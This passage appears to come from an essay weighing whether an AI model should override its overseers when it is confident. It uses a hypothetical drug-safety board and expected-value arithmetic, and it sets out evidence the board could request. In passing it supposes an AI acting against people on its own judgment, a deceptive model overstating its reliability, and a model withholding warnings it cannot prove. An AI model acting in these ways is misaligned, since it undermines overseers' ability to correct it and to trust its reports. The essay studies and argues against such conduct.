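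The argument for this policy is that overseers can't give permission only to the models that are right. If a model may override people whenever it is sure, a mistaken model that is equally sure may do so too. Suppose models are sure enough to override people on 100 occasions and are right on 90 of them. If they save four lives each time they are right and cause 50 deaths each time they are wrong, they save 360 lives and cause 500 deaths. Fewer people would die if these models deferred.

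The policy does worse if mistakes are less deadly. If each mistake killed only 20 people, overriding people would save 360 lives and lose 200. The argument therefore depends on mistakes being much worse than missed opportunities. This is plausible when a model also takes away people's ability to correct it, because then one mistake can lead to many more. The overseers also don't know that the models are right nine times out of ten. A deceptive model would claim to be at least as reliable, and the overseers couldn't check that claim from its confidence.

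None of this would console the families of the eight patients. Anthropic acknowledges that its policy has downsides, including in cases where a model would have done better by acting alone. It thinks they are worth accepting while people have so little ability to verify an AI system's motives and reasoning. A critic could reply that the company doesn't suffer the harm in this case, and that this period could be long if nobody has to improve the means of verification.

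The policy would do even more harm if a model learned to withhold anything it couldn't prove. The board needs to hear unsupported warnings because they might justify a closer look. Members could ask the model to report such warnings separately, with a probability for each, and later count how many came true. They could also take steps that do little damage if the model is wrong, such as stopping new prescriptions for six months and asking for a heart tracing from everyone already taking the drug.

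The model can also provide more evidence without explaining itself. The board could give it the same test as the cardiologist, using old charts from a hospital the model knows nothing about, and see whether it picks out far more of the patients who developed heart trouble than chance would. This would work even if the model could neither describe the pattern nor write a program to detect it. The test could be done in days, so patients wouldn't have to wait two years for the board to take the warning seriously.

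### What to ask for

What the board is missing affects both what it should demand and what its members can honestly write in their decision, which is the part that patients, the manufacturer and the courts will see.

| What the board lacks | What it can ask for | What it can then give as its ground |
|---|---|---|
| Records | **Data:** the files from the other hospitals, with a log of every analysis the model ran | The link between the dip and heart trouble, which others can look for in the same files |
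| The concept that picks out the dip | **A check:** a program or a list of predictions, tested on records the model hasn't seen. **Instruction:** practice charts, if the cardiologist can learn the pattern | The results of the test, even if nobody can explain them. If the lessons work, the cardiologist's own findings as well |
| The model's standard of evidence | **A track record:** the real harms and false alarms that the model's method and the board's would each have produced in old cases | The method's record, if the board is willing to judge methods this way |
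| The model's way of weighing harms | **Data** about the deaths and the pain, and **a refusal to act** on the model's weighting alone | A standard set by the board or by parliament, which patients can dispute |
| Any way to tell which of these is missing | **A track record** on similar warnings. If there is none, **a refusal to act** in ways that are hard to reverse | The model's reliability, stated openly, or the need for temporary precautions while the board investigates |
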